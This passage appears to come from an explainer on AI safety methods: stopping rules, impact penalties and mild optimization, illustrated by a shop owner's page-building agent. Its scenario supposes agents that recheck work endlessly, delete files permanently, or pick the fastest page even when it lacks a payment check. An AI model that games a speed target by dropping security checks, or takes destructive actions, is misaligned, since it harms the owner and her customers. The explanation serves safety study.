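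Methods that act only during training help least with endless correction. A model can stay close to its starting behaviour and still recheck its work a hundred times if it started with that habit. A stopping rule outside the agent is a simpler fix, but the owner must allow for measurement noise when setting it. If readings of a page's load time vary by 0.2 seconds, a rule that accepts the first reading under 2.5 seconds will sometimes accept a page whose true load time is 2.7 seconds.

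When methods have different weaknesses, one can prevent failures that another allows. Arbital suggests giving an agent a small, achievable goal, penalising it for impact, and having it optimise mildly on both counts. The shop owner might have her agent draft fifty pages, discard any that permanently delete files, and choose at random among the ten fastest. If one page in a hundred lacks the payment check, and such pages always load fastest, she gets an unprotected form at most 5% of the time, compared with about 39% if she keeps the fastest of the fifty. She could lower the figure further by inspecting the page she gets, but only if she knows what a payment check looks like.
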